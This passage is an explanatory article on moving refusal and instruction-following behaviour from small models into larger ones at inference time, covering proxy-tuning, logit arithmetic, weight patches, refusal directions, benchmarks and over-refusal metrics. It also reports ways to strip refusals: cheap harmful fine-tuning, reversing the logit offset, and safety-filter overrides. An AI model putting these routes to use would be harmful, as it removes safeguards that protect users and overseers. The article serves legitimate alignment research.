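# Transplanting alignment from one language model into another at inference time

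## What does it mean to transplant alignment at inference time?

Transplanting alignment at inference time means using one language model to make another follow instructions or decline harmful requests, without training the second model further. Inference is the stage when a trained model produces text. The model that supplies the behaviour is the donor, the model that receives it is the recipient, and the recipient plus whatever its operator adds is the combined system. The donor can be much smaller than the recipient. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used a method they call proxy-tuning to steer a 70-billion-parameter model with the outputs of two models, each a tenth of its size.

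### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

One of Liu and colleagues' test prompts asks who really caused the 9/11 attacks, and the candidates for the next token include "Bush", "extrem" and "terror". Suppose these were the only candidates, with made-up logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the logit of "terror" would raise its probability to about 42%, the same as that of "Bush". Adding 2 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

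The model then picks the most likely token, or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and every token before it. An intervention that changes only the first few words of an answer can change everything after them.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce logits. It represents each token as a long vector of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector twice. The attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and then a small network takes the result and adds its own output. The vectors computed in these layers are called activations, and a final matrix turns the last of them into logits. The model computes new activations for every prompt but uses the same weights, which are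 the numbers in its matrices.

Training sets a model's weights. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, while an aligned model is trained further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is any such further training on a smaller dataset. An optimiser repeatedly calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the probability of the desired answers, then adjusts all the weights to make those answers more likely. In a transplant, the recipient model is not fine-tuned.

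### What "alignment" covers

"Alignment" has a modest meaning in these experiments. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as bringing a model's behaviour into line with human values and intentions, and gives the example of a model that refuses harmful instructions. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) formally defines a model's alignment score as the probability that a randomly drawn prompt and the model's answer to it fall in the set of acceptable prompt-answer pairs. In practice, human preference or a judge model determines which answers are acceptable. The definition doesn't consider why the model answers as it does, so a model that gave the same apology to every dangerous request would get a perfect score on a list of dangerous requests.

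A model can refuse most harmful requests and still show poor judgement. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Even before fine-tuning, the model refused 91.5% of general harmful requests but only 8.3% of adversarial prompts about fair lending, and 66.7% of its answers to those prompts justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion. After fine-tuning, it still refused 87.5% of the general requests, but it refused none of the fair-lending prompts, and the share of answers with discriminatory justifications rose to 95.8%.

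### Where a donor can act

A donor can act on the recipient's output scores, generated text, activations or weights. The choice depends largely on what the operator can access.

| Where the donor acts | What passes to the recipient | Shared vocabulary? | Same architecture? | Access to the recipient's weights? | Second model running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | A correction to the logits, or a blend of two sets of probabilities | Yes, unless a translation step bridges the two | No | No, but its output scores | Yes, at every corrected token |
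| Emitted text | Tokens the donor writes, or its choice among drafts | No | No | No, but its text and sometimes its token probabilities | Yes |
| Activations | A fixed direction to add (a steering vector), or activations recorded in the donor | No | Vectors of equal length, or a learned map between them | The operator must be able to change activations mid-run | Not for a fixed vector; patching needs the donor's run or a recording of it |
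| Weights | The difference between two sets of weights, or a small set of added parameters (an adapter) | Normally yes, since the matrices must match | Yes | Yes | No |

The requirement in the vocabulary column rules out many model pairs, because model families usually split text into tokens differently. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built the ALIGNBEAM method for pairs with different vocabularies.

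The last row needs some defence, since it edits weights. Seth and colleagues class weight patches apart from inference-time steering because a patch leaves behind a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights), while steering lasts only as long as the wrapped model is running. But the recipient gets no gradient training. The training happened on another model, and the operator only subtracts one set of weights from another and adds the difference to the recipient's, which takes seconds. The operator can also scale the difference by any factor when loading the model, and the factor matters a good deal. With a medical assistant, Seth and colleagues found that a full-strength patch cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and ruined the model's clinical answers. At a fifth of the strength, the same kind of patch raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%.

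There is also a mathematical reason not to draw the line too sharply. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, start from a refusal direction r, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. They take r from an aligned model and write it into a weight matrix W of a fine-tuned descendant of that model. In the simplest version the new matrix is

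W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

where α sets the strength. If the old matrix produced the output h for some input, the new one produces h + α(r·h) r. The edited weights thus do exactly what an operator would do by adding a multiple of r to the activations on every run. On a medical version of Llama-2-7b-chat this edit cut the success rate of GCG, an automated search for prompts that break refusals, from 31% to 4%. Their full method confines the edit to the directions most active on harmful prompts, so as to disturb ordinary answers less.

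### Why borrow alignment

Liu and colleagues give two practical reasons for transplanting alignment at inference time: tuning the largest models is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it when the developer keeps the weights private. Correcting a large model's output scores requires neither training that model nor having its weights. It does require access to the scores, which providers do not always supply in full. When Liu and colleagues tried their method on GPT-3.5, they could see scores for only the five most likely tokens at each step. The method also adds computation at inference time, because the donor has to run alongside the recipient.

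The third reason is that models tend to lose their refusals when someone fine-tunes them for another purpose. Qi and colleagues showed this early with two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned models on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, making five passes through the data. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten examples raised its share to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents.

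The second experiment used ordinary, benign instruction data and did much less damage. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of replies given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Later papers sometimes merge the two results. Chawla and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues for a large loss of refusals after as few as 100 benign samples, but those 100 samples were harmful.

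Newer work confirms that fine-tuning on harmless data can make models refuse less, and shows that the size of the effect varies widely. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data, and refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Mathematics data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while Dolly, a general instruction set, lowered it by 26 to 44. Programming data barely changed Qwen3-4B's refusal rate but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. The mathematics result is a little surprising, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports earlier work in which benign examples in list or mathematical formats did the most harm. Nobody seems able to predict the loss from the subject of the data alone.

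This loss of safety is not inevitable. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that several had become less safe, but one, UltraMedical, had consistently improved. How a model first learned to refuse may also matter. Huang and colleagues taught base models to give safe answers, then trained them on everyday instructions. Safety declined faster in models taught with safe answers that followed a narrow template than in those taught with varied ones.

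A specialist model may have a low refusal rate because fine-tuning weakened its safety training or because it never had any. Chawla and colleagues list a mathematics model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, among specialists whose fine-tuning degraded safety, yet their appendix describes it as a model without safety training. A transplant would give such a model something new rather than restore what it had lost. Only measuring refusals before and after fine-tuning can show whether there was a loss. Seth and colleagues did this for their medical assistant. Training on 8,000 patient consultations lowered its refusal rate from 87.0% to 57.5% but barely changed its score on medical exam questions, so the exam score alone would not have revealed the loss.

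### Benchmarks and metrics

Most of these experiments draw on the same few sets of prompts. One of them, AdvBench, is a list of 520 openly harmful instructions. It is an easy test, and *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that it contains many near-duplicates and relies heavily on words that reveal the harmful intent. A high refusal rate on AdvBench may therefore reflect sensitivity to a fairly small set of cues.

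*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is broader. Of its 510 items, 200 are direct requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 110 involve images. The remaining 100 are contextual, meaning the request refers to accompanying material. One supplies a voter's profile and asks for a personal email persuading her that Republicans stuffed ballot boxes. Experiments on text-only models leave out the image items and often report the direct and contextual items separately.

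WildJailbreak tests how models handle disguised harmful requests. According to *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), its adversarial harmful subset contains plain harmful requests, each rewritten using two to seven tactics collected from real attempts to get around refusals. A method can do very well on AdvBench but poorly on WildJailbreak.

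Two other benchmarks measure over-refusal, which is when a model declines harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such prompts by having one model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones, then keeping those that a majority of three other models judged safe. It contains 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had wrongly refused, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89), so a gain in refusals means little without the over-refusal rate.

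String matching classifies an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase. Chawla and colleagues use a list of 22, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also the bare words "illegal" and "harmful". The method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misclassifies some answers. It counts a refusal as compliance if it uses none of the listed phrases, and it counts an answer as a refusal if it apologises and then gives the instructions.

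A judge model reads the whole answer and classifies it. Mazeika and colleagues found that their trained classifier agreed with human labels 90.5% of the time on HarmBench's contextual items, compared with 67.5% for the string matching used with AdvBench. General-purpose models can also act as judges. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports how closely a Claude model agreed with a human annotator, corrected for chance on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.91 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.86 on whether it gave usable harmful help.

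How much the choice of measure matters depends on the model under test. For two well-trained chat models, Cui and colleagues found that string matching and GPT-4 differed by only 1.2% and 2.4%. The gap can be larger for base models, which often answer a harmful prompt with repetitive or incoherent text that is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. When Chawla and colleagues tested the base model Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench's direct requests, string matching counted 15.0% of its answers as refusals, while the judge classed 49.1% as free of the harmful behaviour. For the same reason, the refusal rate and the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer, need not add up to 100%. The effect of a transplant into a base model can look considerably larger under string matching than under a judge, because string matching gives the base model a lower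 starting score.

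## How does adding and subtracting model outputs transfer tuning?

Proxy-tuning steers a large base model by the difference between two small models, one of them tuned and the other its untuned original. At each step, all three models compute logits for the same prompt and partial answer, and the combined system draws its next token from

p = softmax(z_large + z_tuned − z_untuned)

The difference z_tuned − z_untuned is the logit offset. It raises the logits of tokens that tuning favoured in the small model and lowers those of tokens it discouraged. All three models then add the chosen token to their text, so the small models continue the combined system's answer rather than their own.

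Liu and colleagues call the tuned small model the expert and the untuned one the anti-expert. The expert is the donor, but its logits alone would not be enough, because they mix the effect of tuning with a small model's general knowledge of language. Subtracting the anti-expert's logits removes much of that general knowledge and leaves the change that tuning made.

### A two-token example

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the only possible first tokens are "Sure" and "Sorry". The logits below are invented.

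| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 2.0 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Small tuned model | 0.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Small untuned model | 1.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Logit offset | −1.5 | +2.5 | |
| Combined system, full strength | 0.5 | 3.0 | 92% |
| Combined system, half strength | 1.25 | 1.75 | 62% |

In the small model, tuning moved "Sorry" from 1.0 behind "Sure" to 3.0 ahead, a shift of 4. Adding the offset to the large model shifts "Sorry" by the same 4, from 1.5 behind to 2.5 ahead. This multiplies the large model's odds (the probability of "Sorry" divided by that of "Sure") by e⁴, or about 55. The half-strength row shows the result of multiplying the offset by a factor α of 0.5 before adding it. Liu and colleagues leave α at 1 in their main experiments.

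The combined system may not refuse reliably even if the donor does, because the outcome also depends on how strongly the large model favors its own answer. If the large model's logit for "Sure" were 6.0 instead of 2.0, the same offset would raise the probability of "Sorry" from 0.4% to only 18%, even though the donor alone would choose "Sorry" 95% of the time.

### From DExperts to proxy-tuning

The equation is older than proxy-tuning. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) combined a pretrained model with small models tuned on text that had a desirable attribute (experts) or an undesirable one (anti-experts). The paper described the result as a product of experts, in which a token gets a high probability only if the experts assign it a high probability and the anti-experts assign it a low one. Multiplying and dividing probabilities is the same as adding and subtracting logits. *DExperts*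 used the method to make generated text less toxic and to control its sentiment. Because the method changes only a model's output, it also worked with small experts on GPT-3.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same arithmetic in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* while studying what a model learns in pretraining and what it learns in fine-tuning. They combined pretraining at one model size with fine-tuning at another, and called the method emulated fine-tuning. In one of their illustrations, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but not the right city. The large base model has learned the facts but might reply with a year. Subtracting the small base model's log-probabilities from the small tuned model's, then adding the difference to the large base model's, produces the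 right city.

They tested this on the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families, with 256 prompts from each of two datasets. A large base model with a small pair's offset closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. The reverse combination, a small base model with a large pair's offset, mostly improved helpfulness. GPT-4 graded both qualities, and its factual grades are only moderately reliable. It agreed with human annotators on whether an answer contained a factual error in 61% of 100 answers, although a careful check of 30 disagreements found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

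A few months later, Liu and colleagues tested the equation on standard benchmarks under the name proxy-tuning and treated it as a practical substitute for tuning a large model.

### Fine-tuning as reward maximisation

There is a theoretical reason to expect the offset to work on a different model. Mitchell and colleagues treat fine-tuning as reinforcement learning, in which training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward function r(x, y) scores the answer y to the prompt x. Training looks for a model p that earns a high average reward without straying too far from the untuned model p₀, so it maximises

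average of r(x, y) − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from p. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as p comes to favour answers that p₀ would rarely give. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. The best possible model is

p*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward:

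r(x, y) = β log(p*(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(p ‖ p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when p equals p*.

The formula for the reward is the useful part. Its last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so has no effect on which answers are better. What remains is the log-ratio of the tuned model to the untuned one, which acts as an implicit reward: it is high for answers that tuning made more likely. Now take the implicit reward from the small pair and use it to "tune" the large base model, with the same β. The best model becomes

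p(y|x) ∝ p_large(y|x) · p_tuned(y|x) / p_untuned(y|x)

and β cancels. Taking logarithms gives the proxy-tuning rule, since a model's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant that softmax removes. (Weak-to-strong search uses the same implicit reward to choose among candidate continuations.)

The derivation applies even if the small model's developers didn't use reinforcement learning, because any tuned model is the best solution for some reward, namely its own log-ratio. It also applies to a badly tuned model, or to two unrelated small models. The derivation therefore identifies the objective that the combined system optimizes, but only experiments can show whether that objective is good.

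### Two approximations

Proxy-tuning matches direct tuning of the large model only if a reward learned by a small pair also suits a large model, which is not guaranteed. Tuning teaches a small model to answer as well as a small model can, and a large model tuned on the same data might learn something different. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the same rule to stop a model from drawing on knowledge of events after a given date. It states the condition in terms of logits, noting that the rule can recover the desired model exactly only if the true change is linear in the logits.

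Two papers from 2026 give some evidence that rewards carry over between model sizes. Both use the same signal as inference-time transplants, the difference between the small tuned and untuned models, but they train the recipient on it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ran reinforcement learning on a small model and then trained a 7B model on the resulting shift. The 7B model outperformed one trained directly with the same number of reinforcement learning steps, and the transfer added only about four hours on eight GPUs.

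*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared different kinds of model pairs, with Qwen3-8B as the recipient. Pairs separated by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the task produced gains of 9.78 to 32.23. Pairs that differed only in size produced much smaller gains, although the bigger model in each pair was better at the task. Subtracting an untuned 1.7B model from a tuned 4B model, instead of subtracting the 4B model's own original, still gave a gain of 25.85. The gains depended on whether the difference within a pair was relevant to the task, and the size of that difference alone did not explain them.

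In the other approximation, Mitchell and colleagues normalise the probabilities separately at each token. The derivation uses a single constant Z(x) for whole answers, but computing it would require summing over every possible answer, and there are far too many. At full strength, normalising at each token makes no difference if the large model and the small untuned model are identical. If they differ, sampling token by token can favour an opening that scores well on its own but that the large model tends to continue badly.

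The error is smaller than it might seem, for a reason that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, make clear. They treat each token as a separate decision and show that a language model's logits can serve as a Q-function, the reinforcement learning term for the total reward expected after an action. For a token a that follows the text s, the log-ratio of an optimally tuned model to its untuned original is

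β log(p*(a|s) / p₀(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where r(s, a) is the reward for the token itself, s′ is the text with the token added, and V is the reward the model can expect from that point on, less the penalty for departing from p₀. In training on human preferences, the reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer, so the word "Sorry" earns nothing by itself. Its log-ratio can still be high, because V rises once the answer has begun as a refusal. The offset for one token thus already contains information about the rest of the answer.

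But V depends on how the small model would continue after "Sorry". Suppose the small model nearly always goes on to refuse, while the large base model often continues with "for the delay, here are the steps". "Sorry" then has a lower value in the large model than the offset implies. The offsets at later tokens may still steer the answer back towards a refusal, which is one reason to apply offsets throughout the answer.

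### Setting the strength of alignment

Decoding-time realignment, or DeRa, makes it possible to examine the normalisation error on its own, because it involves only one size of model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, begin with a reference model, typically one fine-tuned on example answers, and an aligned model trained from it with penalty weight β. They then ask what a different β would have produced. In the formula for the best model, changing β to β/λ raises the factor exp(r/β) to the power λ, so no retraining is necessary in principle:

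p(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) · (p_aligned(y|x) / p_ref(y|x))^λ

Applied one token at a time, this becomes

p = softmax(z_ref + λ(z_aligned − z_ref))

This is the proxy-tuning rule with the reference model as both the recipient and the untuned model. A λ of 0 gives the reference model, and a λ of 1 gives the aligned model. Values above 1 extrapolate to a model trained with a weaker penalty.

When Liu, Guo and colleagues asked the chat model Zephyr-7b how to make a fake credit card, it listed the steps at λ = 0. A little alignment (λ = 1/6) changed the tone of the answer but not yet its substance, since the model disclaimed any support for crime and then gave a general overview anyway. At λ = 1 it advised strongly against the idea, and at λ = 10 it still objected but began to run its words together.

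They also retrained models at several penalty weights to check DeRa's predictions. In a summarisation task with human preference data, they varied λ from 0.5 to 10 and had a PaLM 2 model compare 1,000 pairs of summaries. The realigned and retrained models performed similarly, even above λ = 1, and both sets of results showed that the original penalty had been too strong. Normalising at each token therefore seems to do little harm when the models are the same size. These results don't establish how well the reward from a pair of small models suits a large one.

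Extrapolation can also help newer models, though not consistently. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared DeRa at λ = 2 with full training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, DeRa raised the win rate from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 15.6% to 9.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.2-3B improved on Arena-Hard but did worse on two other benchmarks. One of those two results is doubtful because the table lists identical AlpacaEval2 scores for the two smallest models, which looks like a copying error.

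A similar adjustment can balance two goals. Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7B model purely for helpfulness and another purely for harmlessness, then mixed their implicit rewards in varying proportions to get different trade-offs between the two. Replacing the 7B base model with a 70B one improved the whole range of trade-offs, so the system could be more helpful at the same level of harm.

### What proxy-tuning achieved with Llama 2

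The original proxy-tuning results are now mostly of historical interest because they come from Llama 2, a model family released in 2023. Liu and colleagues used the 7B chat and base models to steer the 70B base model. All figures below are percentages, and higher is better except on ToxiGen.

| Benchmark | 70B base | 7B tuned (donor) | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open instructions), win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
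| GSM (arithmetic word problems), accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic continuations | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers both true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned one. The share ranged from about 53% on GSM, an arithmetic benchmark, to about 121% on the open version of TruthfulQA, where the proxy-tuned model beat the directly tuned one. On GSM, the proxy-tuned model scored 9 points above its donor and almost 20 below the directly tuned model. A small pair can apparently transfer the habit of working through a problem without transferring everything a large model would have gained from the same training.

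The toxicity result is the most relevant to safety. ToxiGen prompts the model to continue a list of hateful statements about a group, and a classifier then decides whether the continuation is toxic. The donor already scored zero, so the combined system only had to preserve the donor's behaviour. The experiment also didn't include harmful instructions like those in HarmBench, so it doesn't show how often the system would refuse them.

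The chat model also received each prompt in its own chat format, while the two base models received plain text. For TruthfulQA, its prompts included an additional instruction to be helpful, honest and safe. The offset therefore reflects the prompt as well as the tuning, so some of the improvement over the base model may come from the instructions rather than the donor's weights. The comparison with direct tuning is still fair, because the 70B chat model received the same format and instruction.

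Using a larger model helped much less when the donor was a specialist. With a 7B donor trained on Python code, the 70B combined system solved 70.7% of the problems in a test of writing Python functions, compared with 68.9% for the donor alone and 89.2% for direct tuning. On programming questions from Stack Overflow, it solved 50.6%, fewer than the donor's 53.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that a larger model's general pretraining adds little once the small model has specialised in a field.

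The offset can nevertheless produce behaviour that the large model would almost never show on its own. In another experiment, the donor was the 7B model fine-tuned on GSM's training examples, whose solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. More than 99.7% of the combined system's answers followed this format, though only the donor had been trained on it.

### Which tokens change

Proxy-tuning usually doesn't change the large model's top choice of token. Liu and colleagues compared the top choices of the 13B base model and its proxy-tuned version at each step. They differed at 13.5% of tokens on GSM, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. Changes were most common at the start of an answer, but correcting only the first few tokens had limited success because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

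In the equations of GSM solutions, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of the equals sign, where the model has to set up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, the words it promoted most often appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style rather than knowledge, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining.

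Mitchell and colleagues instead compared the combined system with the small tuned model. These two also agreed at most tokens and differed sharply at a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the large differences was in the number of calories. The combined system can therefore state different facts from the small tuned model, while it differs from the large base model in how an answer proceeds.

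When Liu and colleagues varied α, the strength of the offset, between 0.2 and 2.0 on TruthfulQA, the share of true answers kept rising as α increased, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. They suggest that a strong offset makes the model decline too many questions. An operator who raises α to get more refusals should expect some of them to be unwarranted.

### Steering GPT-3.5 through five log-probabilities

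Liu and colleagues tried to update GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly stopped in September 2021. OpenAI's interface showed only five log-probabilities and did not allow the model to continue a partly written answer, so the researchers had to restrict the experiment to a single token: the letter A, B, C or D in reply to a multiple-choice question about recent news.

The donor was Llama-2-7B, trained further on news articles. This training raised the share of questions it answered correctly from 28.4% to 37.2%. Its offset raised the score of GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, from 54.2% to 56.5%, a small but statistically significant gain.

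The conditions were favourable, because the articles came from searches for the test questions. The experiment also transferred knowledge of the news rather than safe behaviour. Correcting whole answers from a closed model would require either logits for the full vocabulary at every step or a provider willing to add the offset.

### Reasoning moves the same way

The rule is not specific to alignment, and several papers since 2025 have used it to transfer reasoning. *RAST* (2025) adds the offset from a small model trained with reinforcement learning to a large base model. The offset makes words that change the course of an argument, such as "instead", more likely and leaves ordinary words, such as "of", alone.

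The most detailed results come from *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025). The recipient was Qwen2.5-32B, which normally gives short solutions. The donor was a 1.5B model fine-tuned on long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which tries different approaches, checks results and goes back to fix mistakes. Adding the offset raised the recipient's average score across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming from 35.0% to 42.5%. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, the recipient scored 14.6% alone, the donor scored 16.2% alone, and the combination scored 22.5%.

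The combination therefore did better than either model alone, but far worse than direct tuning. A 32B model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.8% on the same competition, and the offset closed about 30% of the average gap between that model and the untuned one. Using a 7B donor instead raised the combined score to 35.8%. Zhang and colleagues see this as proof that the donor transfers real ability rather than a wordy style, but they don't report the 7B donor's own score, so it's hard to tell how much the large model contributed.

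Other evidence suggests that the offset changes more than style. Inserting "Wait" whenever the large model was about to stop made it write more, but did not improve its accuracy and often sent it into loops. The offset increased both accuracy and the frequency of words associated with checking and backtracking.

Combining the models' outputs also introduced new errors. In one problem about a game, the combined system correctly worked out that a position was winning but listed it as losing a few lines later. It then lost track of the pattern and worked through positions one by one until it ran out of space. In another problem, it repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens and then guessed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that keeping the strength α constant pushes the large model to continue when it lacks the insight to finish, and they suggest lowering α when the text starts to repeat.

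They also tried fitting the donor to its recipient, rather than assuming that a small pair's reward suits a large model. They collected mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, then used DPO to teach the donor to prefer the correct solution, whichever model had written it. This increased the average relative gain from 21.5% to 24.2%. Mathematics and science scores improved, but the programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%.

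The method also works on models newer than Llama 2 and across model families. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B with tuned and untuned versions of the 1B OLMo2 model, and the combination consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. Combining models from different families requires a way to handle their different vocabularies. Cross-model Control, which trains one tiny model to correct several larger ones, also requires this.

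The method that transfers reasoning can also transfer unwanted behaviour. Swapping the tuned and untuned models in the two-token example reverses the offset and lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 18% to 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues list overriding safety filters among the earlier uses of logit arithmetic. The safety of a combined system depends on which pair of models its operator chooses and who controls the strength of the offset.

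### The cost of running three models

For each token, proxy-tuning takes one forward pass (one run through all of a model's layers) of the large model and one of each of the two small models. The compute for a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so two 7B models should add about 20% to the compute needed to run a 70B model, but would more than double the compute needed to run a 13B model.

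Actual delays were somewhat longer. Liu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.4 to 1.6 times at 70B and 2.3 to 2.5 times at 13B, mostly because they ran the models one after another. A trial version that ran them in parallel was about as fast as a directly tuned model but used three GPUs instead of one. Zhang and colleagues also ran their models in turn, and attaching two 1.5B models slowed a 32B model from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. Long reasoning adds more time because the answers contain more tokens. DeRa uses two models of equal size, which doubles both decoding time and memory.

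Speculative decoding can recover much of the lost speed. In the version by Mitchell and colleagues, the small tuned model writes a block of tokens on its own. The large model and the small untuned model then process the whole block at once, and the system keeps the tokens up to the first point where the three models combined would have produced a different one. The small tuned model usually matches the combined output, so the system keeps most tokens. With blocks of eight, a 70B Llama 2 system sped up from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second on one set of prompts and from 6.1 to 15.1 on another, with no change to its output.

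For some purposes, the small models can need almost no compute. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* reports strong results using trigram models, which predict each token from the previous two, to suppress knowledge of later events. Recognising a harmful request usually takes more than two tokens of context, so a donor of refusals would probably have to be a full language model.

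The method adds computation at inference but reduces training time. On the same hardware, Liu and colleagues needed about two and a half hours to fully fine-tune a 7B model on GSM, compared with 39 hours to train a LoRA adapter for the 70B model. Whether the method saves computation overall depends on how much text the system will produce, since training happens once but the extra forward passes are repeated for every token. Zhu and colleagues avoid these extra passes by training the reference model to imitate the mixed logits, which leaves a single model to run. An operator who can't train the recipient can't use this option.

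## Can a small aligned model supply or select a larger model's text?

Proxy-tuning corrects the recipient's logits at every token, using models that share a vocabulary. Nudging, weak-to-strong decoding and weak-to-strong search supply or select text instead. In Nudging, a small aligned model writes occasional words of the answer. In weak-to-strong decoding, it writes the opening and the large model writes the rest. In weak-to-strong search, the large model writes everything, and a pair of small models selects which of its drafts to keep.

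To see where the donor acts, suppose a user asks a large base model how to get onto a neighbour's wifi without the password, and the operator wants a polite refusal followed by legal alternatives.

### Nudging

Nudging is based on the observation that a base model's uncertainty is a fair guide to where an aligned model would have written something else. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, took answers written by aligned models and checked how the matching base models ranked each token. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's top choice was not among the base model's top three. With Llama-2-70b on GSM8K (the arithmetic word problems called GSM above), the base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but those positions included over 80% of the alignment-related ones.

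The method turns this into a rule with a single threshold, γ. At each step, the system keeps the base model's most likely token if its probability is at least γ. Otherwise, the small aligned model continues the text, the system takes the first word of that continuation, and the base model resumes from there. Fei and colleagues set γ to 0.3 or 0.4 on standard benchmarks and to 0.4 or 0.5 on open-ended and safety prompts.

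The system uses whole words from the small model because single tokens could be completed as the wrong word. Llama-2-7b-chat often began with "Sure", which the base model would complete as "Surely", and the answers that followed were usually worse. The small model can also end the answer. Each time the system uses it, it writes up to 16 tokens, and if it finishes the answer within them, the system appends the whole passage and stops.

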